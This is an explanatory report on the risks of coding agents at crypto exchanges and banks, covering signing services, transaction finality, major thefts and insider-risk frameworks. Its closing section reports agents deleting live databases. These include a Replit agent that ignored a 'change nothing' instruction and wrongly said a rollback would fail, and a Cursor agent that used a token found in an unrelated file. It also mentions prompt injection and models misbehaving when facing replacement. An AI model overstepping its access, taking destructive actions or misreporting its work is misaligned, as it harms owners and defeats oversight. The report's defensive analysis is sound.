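# Coding agents inside organizations that hold irreversible high-value assets

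## How these organizations move money, and where coding agents work

A cryptocurrency exchange is a company where customers buy, sell and store digital coins. A custodian stores coins for other institutions, such as funds and banks. Banks, card networks and payment firms do comparable work with ordinary currency. Software carries out nearly every transfer at all of these organizations, and engineers now produce a good part of that software with coding agents. These are AI systems that read and write code, run commands and use tools over many steps, with access that a user or employer has granted them. Engineers at most businesses can repair a bad software change after the fact, but at an exchange the change may already have sent coins away, and many such transfers cannot be reversed.

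### Keys, signatures and wallets

A blockchain is a public ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Each ordinary address on it has a pair of keys. The private key is a secret number, up to 78 digits long on Bitcoin and Ethereum. Anyone who has the private key can calculate the public key from it, and then the address from the public key. The scheme's security depends on the reverse calculation being impractical.

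To send coins, the owner's software writes out the amount, the sending address and the receiving address, then combines them with the private key to produce a signature, a number that is valid only for that transfer and that key. The computers that maintain the ledger check the signature against the public key. If it is valid and the address holds enough coins, they record the transfer. Changing a single digit of the amount or the destination invalidates the signature, so nobody can alter a signed transfer on its way. The check doesn't show who used the key or whether the company that owns it approved the payment.

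In *Crypto*, a September 2021 article for security staff at financial firms, Bevilacqua compared the public key to a debit card number and the private key to a PIN. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a bank that receives a correct PIN can still decline the payment or refund it later, and nobody on the Bitcoin network can do either.

A wallet holds keys, while the coins themselves exist only as entries on the ledger. A hot wallet keeps its keys on connected systems, ready for automatic use, and a cold wallet keeps them offline for people to use by hand. Exchanges usually pay customers from hot wallets, keep most of their holdings in cold ones, and top up the hot wallets when they run low. Bevilacqua noted that hot wallets carry the higher risk of theft. They can also hold very large balances. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) traced about $6.4 billion that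 left the hot wallets of Binance, the largest exchange, on October 29, 2026.

### The withdrawal path

A customer's balance at an exchange is a line in the exchange's own database. The coins behind it sit at addresses whose keys the exchange controls, and they leave only when somebody makes a withdrawal. Arrangements differ between firms, but the usual course is this:

1. The customer logs in, names an amount and a destination address, and confirms with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.
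2. The exchange's software compares the amount with the customer's balance and sets that sum aside.
3. Other programs look for trouble. They may compare the destination with sanctions lists, notice that the customer changed a password an hour ago, or find that the day's withdrawals have passed a limit. Large or odd requests go to an employee.
4. The approved request goes to the signing service, the internal system that receives transfer requests and has the organization's keys sign them.
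5. The exchange sends the signed transfer to the blockchain network, waits for the network to record it, and updates its own books.

The keys may be stored in a tamper-resistant device (a hardware security module, or HSM) or exist only as shares on several machines (multiparty computation, or MPC). Some wallets need signatures from several keys (multisig). For everyday withdrawals from hot wallets, firms generally automate whichever arrangement they use, so a request from the signing service is enough to start the signing process.

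Other systems do most of the checking in this sequence before a request reaches the signing service. They establish who the customer is and whether the payment looks normal. Some signing services repeat part of that work or apply their own limits, while others accept what the upstream systems send.

A bank payment follows similar steps until the end. When a company asks its bank to pay a supplier abroad, the bank's software checks the balance, screens the names and looks for signs of fraud. For larger sums, one employee typically enters the order and another releases it. The bank then sends a message over a network such as Swift, a cooperative that connects more than 11,000 institutions. The message contains only an instruction to another bank, which debits an account that the sending bank holds there and passes the funds on toward the payee. A payment firm such as Stripe, which processes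 payments for online businesses, also sends orders to card networks and banks, almost entirely automatically.

The receiving bank acts on a message because it carries cryptographic proof that it came from the sending bank's systems. Like the computers on a blockchain, the receiving bank cannot tell whether anyone at the sending bank meant to send it. Unlike a bitcoin transfer, though, a bank transfer passes through an institution with its own staff and controls, which can question or hold the order before releasing the money and can sometimes recover funds.

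### The software path

Bevilacqua said that a firm holding crypto must protect both its wallets and the code of its platform. The code needs protection because every automated check on the withdrawal path is a program, and engineers change those programs all the time. Those changes go through a separate route from withdrawals, but they can also affect the money.

A code change begins on a developer's machine, where the developer edits a copy of the code and tries it out. The developer then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the repository, the shared store that holds the code and its whole history. A colleague reads the pull request and approves it or sends it back. The deployment pipeline is a chain of systems that builds the approved code into a program that can run, usually adding libraries that outsiders wrote, then tests the program and puts it into live operation.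 The live services include the signing service and the systems that send it requests.

Someone who controls this route can get past the checks on withdrawals, because those checks come from it. A limit on withdrawal size holds only while the running program contains it. The signing service commonly checks whether a request is legitimate by the credentials of the internal system that sent it, so whoever takes over that system can send requests that no customer made and no reviewer saw. The intruder doesn't need to learn a private key, only to gain signing authority, which is the practical ability to make a key sign.

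An intruder can also enter partway through the process. Engineers who keep live systems running often have direct access to them for repairs, which bypasses the review and the pipeline. Binance's first account of its theft fits this pattern. Martin (2026), in *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds*, quotes the company as saying that an attacker may have gone from an engineer's laptop to an internal service and submitted withdrawals there, and that it had found no evidence of a leaked key. Chainalysis found that several of the emptied wallets appeared to have made ordinary signed transfers on the blockchains.

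Taking over a program other than the signing service at an exchange yields much less if the signing service enforces its own limit on outgoing value and only a few people can change its code. The same is true at a bank, where the program that writes payment messages is also software that somebody maintains.

### What a coding agent is and what it can reach

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program that carries out the actions the model selects. The program gives the model a task and some of the relevant files. The model outputs an action, such as opening another file, changing a line or running the tests. The program performs the action and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model marks the task as complete. A task may take dozens or hundreds of cycles. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cognition's Devin all work in roughly this way.

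An agent can read the code it is working on and, unless somebody restricts it, many other files on the same machine. Firms often also connect it to bug reports, internal documentation, system logs and web pages. It can run commands, which let it do most of what a person at that keyboard could do, such as install a library, query a database or propose a change to the repository. If its account has the necessary rights, it can also start a deployment.

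Those rights depend on where the agent runs. An agent on a developer's laptop normally acts under the developer's own account. If the developer is logged in to the repository and the company's cloud servers, the agent can usually use both sessions, and its actions appear under the developer's name. This is delegated access, meaning permissions that an agent uses on behalf of a person or service. The organization can instead run the agent on a separate machine and give it its own account, with permissions that fit the task. This follows least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the access its work requires. This arrangement takes more effort to set up, and the agent will sometimes lack something it needs.

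Agents also differ in how often they stop to ask for approval. With permission prompts on, an agent waits for a person to allow certain kinds of actions, such as running an unfamiliar command. In an unattended mode, it works without stopping and the person sees the outcome. Many setups fall in between, with a list of harmless commands that need no approval. Switching off the prompts removes the person who might have refused an action, so only the limits of the account and the machine restrict the agent. It does not by itself expand what the agent's account can do.

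Some firms therefore restrict the machines on which agents or employees work. Stripe runs its in-house agents unattended on development machines cut off from live systems and the internet. Anchorage Digital, a US crypto custodian, restricts its human staff in a comparable way. According to Basis Desk's *Crypto Execs Warn of Autonomous AI Exploit Surge* (2026), Anchorage co-founder Diogo Mónica told a conference in November that employees may use only managed Chromebooks, which connect to development environments in the cloud. Mónica estimated that this had cut internal exposure by 90% to 95%, and warned against connecting company email to AI agents. Basis Desk's item is an AI-written digest of a report by the news site Decrypt, and it gives no basis for the estimate. The reasoning behind the measure is still sound, because an agent or intruder on such a laptop would find little to use.

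### How far firms have adopted agents, and who may deploy

Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the US exchange Coinbase, wrote on X in September 2025 that AI generated about 40% of the company's daily code and that he wanted more than half by October. He added that people had to review and understand the code and that some parts of the business could not use it. The 40% figure does not distinguish suggestions a developer accepted line by line from work an agent did alone.

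Stripe's count is easier to interpret. In February 2026, its engineers described the company's coding agents, called minions, on its blog. An employee gives a minion a task, often in a chat message, and the minion returns a finished pull request. Stripe was then merging more than a thousand of these a week. None contained human-written code, and a person reviewed each one.

Banks were also starting to use AI agents. Goldman Sachs's technology chief, Marco Argenti, told CNBC in July 2025 that the bank would start with hundreds of instances of the coding agent Devin and might expand to thousands, alongside about 12,000 human developers. BNY, one of the world's largest custodians of conventional securities, told the Wall Street Journal that summer that it had dozens of AI "digital employees" with their own logins. Some repaired weaknesses in code, and others validated payment instructions.

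All these figures come from the firms themselves, and the newest is almost ten months old. Models have improved a great deal since, so the present numbers are probably higher. None of them measures how much agents contribute to signing services in particular.

The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of risk, because writing code and deploying it are separate rights. An agent could write nearly all the code at an exchange and still be unable to deploy any of it, if people approve each change and only the pipeline can deploy. Its mistakes would reach the money only if a reviewer missed them. Another agent might write very little code but run on the laptop of an engineer who administers live systems. If it can use that engineer's sessions, it could reach the signing service with a few commands.

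### Crypto theft in 2025 and 2026

Chainalysis, a company that traces funds on blockchains, counted about $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency thefts in 2025 and attributed $2.02 billion of that to North Korea, according to Tom's Hardware's *North Korean hackers stole record $2 billion in crypto in 2025* (2025). The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* gives the same total across 656 incidents and attributes only 79 of them, worth $2.06 billion, to North Korean groups. Fortune (2025) reported that a single February theft of $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit made up roughly 40% of the year's losses.

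The first half of 2026 was quieter. TRM Labs, a competitor of Chainalysis, counted $972 million in thefts worldwide from January to June, $643 million of it by North Korean groups, according to a July 6 report on the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The Binance theft followed, and the next day TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* raised the company's North Korean total for 2026 to $7.4 billion and put the country's share of all hacking losses that year at 85%. Those two numbers imply worldwide losses of about $8.7 billion. Chainalysis puts the share at nearly 89%, according to Lee (2026), in *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*.

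Michael Coates, chief information security officer of the Solana Foundation, which supports the Solana blockchain, gave another figure for 2026 at the same November conference. According to Basis Desk, he said that thieves had taken more than $7.5 billion across the industry that year, out of $13 billion over the past decade. His numbers probably come from TRM Labs' totals for North Korea alone, which are nearly the same: $7.4 billion in 2026 and $12.8 billion since 2017. They can hardly cover the whole industry, because a ten-year total of $13 billion would leave almost no room for thieves with no known link to North Korea, who took well over $1 billion in 2025 alone.

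These yearly totals depend heavily on one or two events. Without Binance, the worldwide figure for 2026 through October would be roughly $2.3 billion, well below that of 2025. TRM Labs attributes 100 incidents since 2017 to North Korea, and five of them account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion total. It says most of the money came from a few "infrastructure compromises", in which attackers get into the systems that surround the keys.

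## What makes a transfer irreversible

Victims of thefts like those at Bybit and Binance can seldom take the money back, so the damage lasts. A transfer is final once neither the sender nor the system that carried it can reverse it. Finality can be technical, legal or practical, and a payment is often final in one sense but not another. For example, a bank transfer may be irreversible under the payment system's rules while the payee still has the money and a court can order its return.

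### Technical, legal and practical finality

A transfer is technically final when it can't be erased from the ledger, and on Bitcoin this finality arrives gradually. The network adds a batch of transfers, called a block, about every ten minutes, and each block builds on the one before it. To erase a payment, an attacker would have to build a rival chain that branches off before the payment's block and overtakes the rest of the network. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous designer, calculated the odds in the 2008 paper that introduced it. If an attacker controls a share q of the computing power and everyone else controls p = 1 − q, with q smaller than p, the chance of ever making up a deficit of z blocks is (q/p)^z, which shrinks quickly as z grows. Nakamoto then allowed for the blocks an attacker could prepare while the recipient waits. With those included, an attacker with a tenth of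 the computing power has roughly a 0.02% chance of erasing a payment if the recipient waits for six blocks, or about an hour.

Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, has a sharper cutoff. Participants deposit ether, its currency, as security and then vote on each block, which normally becomes final after about 13 minutes. Reversing a final block would require participants with at least a third of all deposited ether to break the rules, and the software would destroy their deposits. These guarantees are meant to protect people who accept coins as payment, but they make a theft just as hard to reverse.

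The people who run a blockchain can still undo a loss by agreeing to change its software, but they rarely do. In 2016 a thief drained about 3.6 million ether from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. Most of the network then adopted new software that moved the coins to where investors could reclaim them, while a minority kept the old ledger as a separate currency. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed shared code that several hundred Ethereum wallets depended on, which locked up about 514,000 ether, then worth more than $150 million. Nobody had stolen anything and the owners were known, but the community never agreed on a repair. Leading Ethereum developers also rejected calls to undo the Bybit theft.

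A transfer becomes legally final at a moment fixed by law or by the payment system's rules. After that, it stands even if the sender objects or goes bankrupt. A payment over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large dollar transfers, becomes final when the Fed credits the receiving bank's account. The EU's 1998 Settlement Finality Directive protects transfers in designated systems if a participant becomes insolvent. Banks pass on incoming money within minutes, so a court that reversed one failed bank's payments could cause other banks that had relied on them to fail.

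A payment can be final even if the recipient has no right to keep it. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pass on about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them almost $900 million of its own money. Some lenders returned their share, while others kept about $500 million. A federal court ruled in their favor in 2021, and an appeals court reversed that ruling in September 2022. The reversal came two years after the payment, even though Citibank knew who had its money and the recipients were investment firms with offices and lawyers.

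Practical finality means that the victim can trace the money but not retrieve it. Public ledgers make this common. The Binance thieves took 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $1.2 billion, directly from the exchange. Three weeks later, the coins were still in 19 publicly visible addresses, according to findings from the tracing company Elliptic summarized in Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). Even if a judge orders the thieves to return the coins, only someone with the private keys can move them.

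### Payments and errors that people can reverse

Card networks' rules allow payments to be reversed. A customer often has up to 120 days to dispute a charge with the bank that issued the card. That bank can then take the money back from the merchant's bank, which collects it from the merchant. This procedure, called a chargeback, works because the merchant has signed a contract and usually wants to keep accepting cards. If the merchant has vanished, the merchant's bank or payment firm bears the loss. A company can therefore undo a coding agent's mistake that charges customers twice, though at some expense, but it will probably not recover money that the agent mistakenly pays out to a fraudster.

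Ordinary software errors are often easier to repair than mistaken transfers. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. The agent reported that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, would not work, but Lemkin tried one and got the data back. Backups help because their owner controls every copy that matters. An exchange that has lost coins can also restore yesterday's software and customer database, but the database would then list coins that the exchange no longer has.

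### The Bangladesh Bank theft

Bank transfers fall between these extremes, as the theft from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016 showed. Thieves who had taken over computers at Bangladesh Bank used valid credentials to send 35 payment orders over Swift to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank kept dollars.

| Stage | Orders | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 35 | $951 million |
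| Stopped in New York | 30 | $850 million |
| Paid | 5 | $101 million |
| Paid toward Sri Lanka and returned | 1 | $20 million |
| Paid to accounts in the Philippines | 4 | $81 million |
| Recovered from the Philippines within the year | – | about $15 million |

Luck played a large part in stopping the 30 orders. Reuters later reported that staff looked more closely because the word "Jupiter", from the address of a bank branch in Manila, also appeared in the name of a shipping company under sanctions. The $20 million came back because banks along the route questioned a misspelled payee name before anyone could withdraw the money.

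The $81 million reached accounts at that Manila branch. Bangladesh Bank's staff discovered the theft over the weekend. On Monday, February 8, a public holiday in Manila, they asked the Philippine bank to stop the payments. The branch released most of the money the next day. Much of it went through casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law did not yet cover, and the trail largely ended there.

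Checks before payment saved 89% of what the thieves tried to take. Of the $81 million that arrived in Manila, investigators recovered less than a fifth in the first year, even though every account was in someone's name at a regulated bank. The transfers could be reversed only while an institution still held the money and had a reason to look at it. After that, the victim was in much the same position as a victim of bitcoin theft.

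### Who can freeze a coin

Some digital coins also have an institution that can intervene after a theft. A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed price, usually one dollar. The two largest are USDT, from Tether, and USDC, from Circle. A program on the blockchain records who owns the tokens, and the issuer can add an address to a blocked list, after which the program rejects any transfer from it. The theft stays on the ledger, but the thief can't move the tokens from that address. The issuer may also be able to cancel the blocked tokens and create new ones for the rightful owner.

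Neither bitcoin nor ether has an issuer or such a list. An exchange can freeze bitcoin that a thief deposits there, because the exchange then holds the keys, but nobody can freeze it at an address whose key the thief holds.

Whether a transfer of ether is technically final can depend on which network it is on. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a Security Council with emergency powers. According to Radar Digital, after the Binance theft the council moved about $32 million from an address linked to the attackers into a protected wallet. The thieves lost the coins even though they had valid keys.

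### What came back after Bybit and Binance

Two months after the February 2025 theft of roughly $1.4 billion from Bybit, its chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported that exchanges and issuers had frozen 3.84% of the funds, about $54 million. Investigators could still trace another 68.57% but had lost track of the rest.

Binance did far better than Bybit. According to Binance's November 3 account, covered in AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets were frozen, or 45% of the $6.34 billion it says it lost. The main reason is probably that a large part of Binance's loss was in stablecoins, whereas Bybit lost ether and tokens tied to ether. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said that Tether and Circle blocked about $2.4 billion in roughly the first hour, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance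 Theft Funds* (2026). Only about 11% of the rest of the loss was frozen.

The total has barely changed since the first day. Binance's *Security Incident Update* of October 30 put it at about $3 billion. The latest official count, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (November 23, 2026), is more than $2.9 billion. That figure covers assets that the government helped with "freezing, seizing, and/or the return of", with no breakdown by category.

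A freeze stops the thief from moving the coins but returns nothing to the victim. A court may next restrain or seize the coins, which puts them under legal control. Prosecutors can then ask for forfeiture, which transfers ownership to the government, and only after that can the government give the property to the victim. The same coins may pass through all these stages and be announced at each one. Greig (2026), in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*, reported that the $1.2 billion covered by a court authorization was part of $2.7 billion already frozen. The forfeiture action of November 23, for about $1.17 billion, also concerns assets already under restraint, as Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026) points out. Adding the announced amounts together would therefore count much of the money three times. A stablecoin issuer has agreed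 to create replacement tokens if the prosecutors win.

The amount returned to Binance is not public. One independent investigator estimated it at $32 million, or half a percent of the loss, but that money was in Arbitrum's protected wallet, and only a vote under the network's governance can release it. On November 18, Binance also obtained a worldwide freezing order for up to $6.5 billion from a court in Abu Dhabi, which does not mean that anyone has secured that amount. Elliptic counted $2.35 billion still in addresses linked to the theft on November 20, mostly in ether and bitcoin. Subtracting this and the frozen assets from Elliptic's estimated total leaves about $1.2 billion that had moved elsewhere.

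### The argument for controls that work beforehand

These cases are the basis of an argument about coding agents, which the following sections test:

1. Some acts cannot be undone.
2. Detection afterwards recovers only part of the value.
3. A coding agent, or someone steering one, may reach such an act faster than people can respond.
4. So the decisive controls must work before the act and lie outside what the agent can change.

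An organization that makes one of these transfers cannot reverse it alone. Most could be undone if another party agreed, such as an issuer, a foreign bank or the majority of a network, but the organization cannot count on that agreement.

The second step is well supported, though the share of funds recovered varies widely. Blockchain.News' *Binance Research* (2026), an aggregator's digest of Binance's research, reports that 8.3% to 13.2% of stolen funds were recovered in 2025. It is a weak source, and Binance has an interest in showing that the industry recovers money, but even at the top of this range, most stolen funds were not recovered.

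The evidence for the third step is mixed. The Binance thieves emptied five hot wallets of 233 million XRP, another cryptocurrency, in four minutes. An internal alert went off and staff suspended withdrawals, but permissions that the attackers had set up on the blockchains continued to work. Staff had to devise new procedures to revoke them, and the last unauthorized transfer left nearly four hours after the first. The attackers were clearly too fast for staff, but they were using a prepared script. They had used an internal AI tool nine days earlier, while gaining access to developers' machines. Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) reports that Elliptic's tracing of the stolen coins gave no evidence that AI agents made the decisions. The theft therefore shows that automation can move faster than people can respond, but not how much an agent adds to that advantage, which is nothing if the agent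 has no route to the signing service.

Irreversibility and speed explain why a control must work before the transfer, but not why it must be beyond the agent's reach. That second requirement needs a premise missing from the list, which is that the agent might alter the control, through error or because someone has taken over its access. How likely the agent is to do so depends on who must approve changes to the control and which system enforces it.

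### Can firms absorb, insure or freeze their losses?

One could argue that an exchange can pay for occasional thefts, as shops pay for shoplifting, and Binance did pay. The Korea Herald's *Binance says all asset losses from N. Korea-linked cyberattack covered* (2026) reports that by November 12 the company had committed more than $6.34 billion from its emergency fund, a futures insurance fund and its treasury. This restored customers' balances within two weeks, in effect reversing the theft for them.

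Few other firms could have covered the loss. Binance's emergency fund is meant to hold about $1 billion, less than a sixth of the loss, so most of the money had to come from elsewhere. The Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin lost about $305 million in 2024, needed help from its group companies to cover its customers' losses, and then closed. WazirX, in India, lost about $235 million the same year, nearly half its holdings, and suspended trading and withdrawals for more than a year.

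Repayment doesn't undo the other harms either. Binance's customers withdrew a net $4.72 billion in the days after the theft, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026). The exchange was already restoring services then, but it didn't lift a freeze on crypto withdrawals until about four weeks after the attack, according to Cabral's *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'* (2026). The thieves also keep whatever nobody has frozen, and US officials say North Korea uses such money for its weapons programs.

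Insurance spreads a loss among more companies, up to a limit. Coinbase disclosed in 2019 that its policy for hot wallets covered up to $255 million. Limits may have risen since, but Binance lost about 25 times that sum in one evening. An insurer that covered a loss of that size would want to know which controls could prevent a claim, and would probably price the policy accordingly.

Freezing is the best of these answers. It stopped nearly half of the largest crypto theft on record, and the stablecoin issuers acted faster than Binance could shut off its own transfers. A firm that holds mostly stablecoins can reasonably expect a quick alarm to help it more than it would help a firm that holds bitcoin. Fast detection is worth paying for in either case, which is consistent with step 4, because that step concerns only which controls are decisive.

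But the victim doesn't control a freeze. Tether took 37 minutes to block the stolen tokens on Ethereum, and thieves who convert their stablecoins faster than that avoid the freeze. According to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026), Elliptic had traced about $175 million of the Binance money into some 2,300 bitcoin by November 7. Bitcoin has no issuer that can freeze it.

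## Whether a coding agent counts as an insider

Controls that act before a transfer must also work against people who already have access, because every exchange or bank has to give some of its staff access to the money. Security teams call these people insiders and manage the risk with routines such as background checks on applicants and alerts about odd logins. A coding agent also works with access that somebody has granted it. But security teams designed these routines for employees, and some of the routines depend on things an agent doesn't have, such as a work history or a salary to lose.

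### The definition and its kinds

A widely used definition comes from CERT, a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that has studied insider cases since 2001. The seventh edition of CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman et al., 2021) defines an insider threat as the potential for someone who has or had authorized access to critical assets to use it, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that could harm the organization. The definition does not depend on motive, so it covers a clerk who deletes the wrong file as well as a thief. NPSA, the British government's authority on protective security, reviewed the literature and found that most definitions of an insider depend on access and leave out malice.

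The CERT guide draws on more than 3,000 cases in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. It therefore leaves out incidents that employers settled quietly, and probably many honest mistakes.

Security staff often sort insiders into three kinds. A malicious insider intends to steal or do damage. A negligent insider makes a mistake or breaks a rule without meaning harm. A compromised insider is someone whose access an outsider has taken over, for instance by tricking them into running malware. CERT groups negligent and compromised insiders together as unintentional. Beebe and Chang (2019), in *Cybersecurity*, single out people who knowingly break a rule because they think it serves the organization, such as an employee who skips a security check to finish a job on time. Coding agents that cause damage often resemble this group.

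A coding agent is not an insider under the literal wording of these texts. The CERT guide defines a member of the workforce as "a human person". Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) found the same limit in most of the US government's insider rules, which refer to "a person" or to "personnel". Their memo, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, from the AI testing company Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argues that the government should close this gap.

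Rewording the definition of an insider to include agents would be easy. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary by Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer for the British defense institute RUSI, proposes replacing "person" with "entity". Martin and Mercer's definition is narrower than CERT's because it requires the insider to betray trust by exploiting access for unauthorized purposes. An agent that wiped a database by accident would be an insider under CERT's definition, if amended the same way, but arguably not under theirs. Beebe and Chang's definition is the broadest and includes any trusted actor on a network, even devices and software. It gives a security team little help in deciding what to watch, since even an office printer would qualify. It is harder to determine whether the methods organizations use against human insiders would work on an agent, and those methods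 have a mixed record even with people.

### Bribed staff and false employees

From late December 2024, criminals paid several customer support workers outside the United States to copy records from Coinbase's internal systems. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notifications* lists 69,461 people affected and gives the cause as "insider wrongdoing". The stolen data included names, addresses, images of identity documents and account balances. According to Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), the criminals wanted a list of customers to contact while posing as Coinbase. They then demanded $20 million from the company in return for their silence. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction. In December 2025, police in India arrested a former support agent, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent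 Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

None of the bribed workers could reach a private key or move a customer's money, but Coinbase still faced large costs because some customers believed the impostors and sent their own coins away. In a filing to the US securities regulator, Coinbase (2025) first estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million. Its next annual report, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026), lists $311.2 million in cash paid during 2025 for reimbursements and legal costs. A coding agent that repairs a support tool may be able to read the same records as the bribed workers, so it could still cause harm without access to the signing service.

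Coinbase's monitoring also partly worked. It flagged workers who opened records without a business reason, and the company dismissed them. But Coinbase concluded that these cases belonged to a single campaign only after the extortion email arrived on May 11, 2025. The workers' motive was easy to understand, given that White, who writes a newsletter on the crypto industry, cites reports that support staff earned less than $5,000 a year.

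North Korean programmers get inside companies by applying for remote jobs under stolen or borrowed identities. Helpers in the United States receive the company laptops and keep them running at home so that the new employee appears to be in the country. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, from April 2026, describes an operation that used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get work at more than 100 US companies and earned over $5 million. An earlier case in Arizona was larger. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* reports 68 stolen identities and 311 defrauded businesses.

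Vetting did not stop these workers. In another case, three Americans lent their names to overseas workers, who then got through video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting, according to the Justice Department. Many of these hires seem to have wanted the wages, but some stole data and extorted their employers. At a crypto firm, a programmer can take the money directly. In June 2025, US prosecutors charged four North Koreans over thefts from two such firms. They alleged that one of the men, a developer at an Atlanta blockchain company, changed the code of two programs that held the company's coins and took about $740,000.

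### What carries over to an agent

*The Agentic Insider* (Udell, 2026) describes the traditional insider program as a mix of background checks, access limited to the person's role, and monitoring for behavior such as opening a database at 2 a.m. Such programs are based on several assumptions about people, some of which fit coding agents much better than others.

Testing is a rough equivalent of vetting. A model has no personal history to check, but a firm can give it thousands of trial tasks, including some with planted temptations. Pistillo and colleagues recommend such tests, in conditions that match the particular job. The results can soon be out of date, because the vendor may replace the model a month later. A weakness that the tests miss will also be present in every copy of the model, whereas a bank's human employees differ in character.

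Motive is mostly irrelevant to the insider risk from a coding agent. Nobody can bribe an agent to copy customer records, and it has no debts or grievances for a manager to notice. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity (2026)* attributes the insider risk of agents to their autonomy, whereas the acts of human insiders depend on motivation and limited attention. The lack of motive makes an agent safer than an underpaid support worker in this respect, but the advantage is smaller than it seems because an outsider may be able to steer an agent with planted text (prompt injection), which costs less than a bribe.

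Fear of dismissal doesn't transfer to agents either. An employee considering theft could lose their job and perhaps their liberty, but an agent has neither. Removal works better on agents than on people, since an administrator can cancel an agent's account in seconds. But the threat of removal may not deter a model at all. In the best-known experiment on harmful agents, the prospect of replacement was one of the conditions that led models to misbehave.

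Alerts for activity outside working hours lose most of their value when agents run unattended overnight. An organization can instead tie an agent's access to an assigned task, so that any activity without an open task looks suspicious.

The assumption of one identity per person fails when an agent runs under a developer's login. The North Korean schemes broke the same assumption in a different way, by using one stolen identity on several payrolls. For agents, the straightforward remedy is to give each one its own account.

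The idea of a known pattern of behavior applies partly to coding agents. The CERT guide advises organizations to establish what is normal for each member of the workforce and look for departures from it. A general-purpose coding agent might edit forty repositories one day and none the next, and a new model version can change its behavior overnight. But an agent with one narrow job has a steadier pattern than most people, and the software that runs it can record every command. In their RUSI commentary, Martin and Mercer expect AI insiders to be harder to find than human ones, because AI systems can take in more information and are better at spotting patterns in it. Little evidence supports this forecast so far, and they note that few real cases have come to light.

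By a rough count, two-thirds of the CERT guide's 22 recommended practices would apply to an agent with little change. These include least privilege, separation of duties, control over system changes, and secure backups. The practices that don't apply mostly concern the workplace, such as reducing stress, handling conflicts, and rewarding loyalty. So the parts of an insider program that limit access apply to agents much better than the parts that try to predict who will do harm.

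### Agents that destroyed live data or services

Coding agents have already caused damage that CERT would class as unintentional. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare.

| Case | Task | Access the agent had | Damage | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Build a business application; at the time, change nothing | Write access to the live database | Deleted records of about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies | Yes, with a rollback |
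| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Make changes to a cloud service | An engineer's permissions, broader than expected | 13-hour interruption to one service in one region | Yes |
| DataTalks.Club, early 2026 | Move a website to a shared cloud account | Rights to create and delete everything in the setup | Deleted the live database and its automatic backups | Yes, after about a day |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine work in a test environment | An access token that it found in an unrelated file | Deleted the live database and the backups stored with it | Yes, within days |

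In three of these cases, including Jason Lemkin's Replit case, the owners published the accounts themselves. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course site DataTalks.Club, lost two and a half years of students' work when Claude Code removed the site's cloud setup during a cleanup. He blamed himself for letting the agent carry out deletions and has since done them by hand. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, wrote that an agent in the Cursor programming tool tried to fix a login problem by deleting a storage volume, which took nine seconds.

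The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four unnamed people, that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had decided to delete and recreate a system that customers used. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* dates the 13-hour interruption to mid-December. Amazon disputes the Financial Times account. In its public reply, it attributed the incident to "user error", specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and said that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It added that the interruption affected only a service for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said that by default Kiro asks for authorization before acting, and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. The Financial Times also reported a second incident,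 but Amazon denied that it had affected its cloud business.

Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same error but pointed out that no person had. The permissions made the deletion possible, but the agent chose to carry it out. To show that the agent added no risk, Amazon would need to compare how often people and agents with the same permissions make such a choice, and its statement contains no such figures. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which fits its diagnosis. Replit responded similarly by separating the databases its agent uses during development from live ones.

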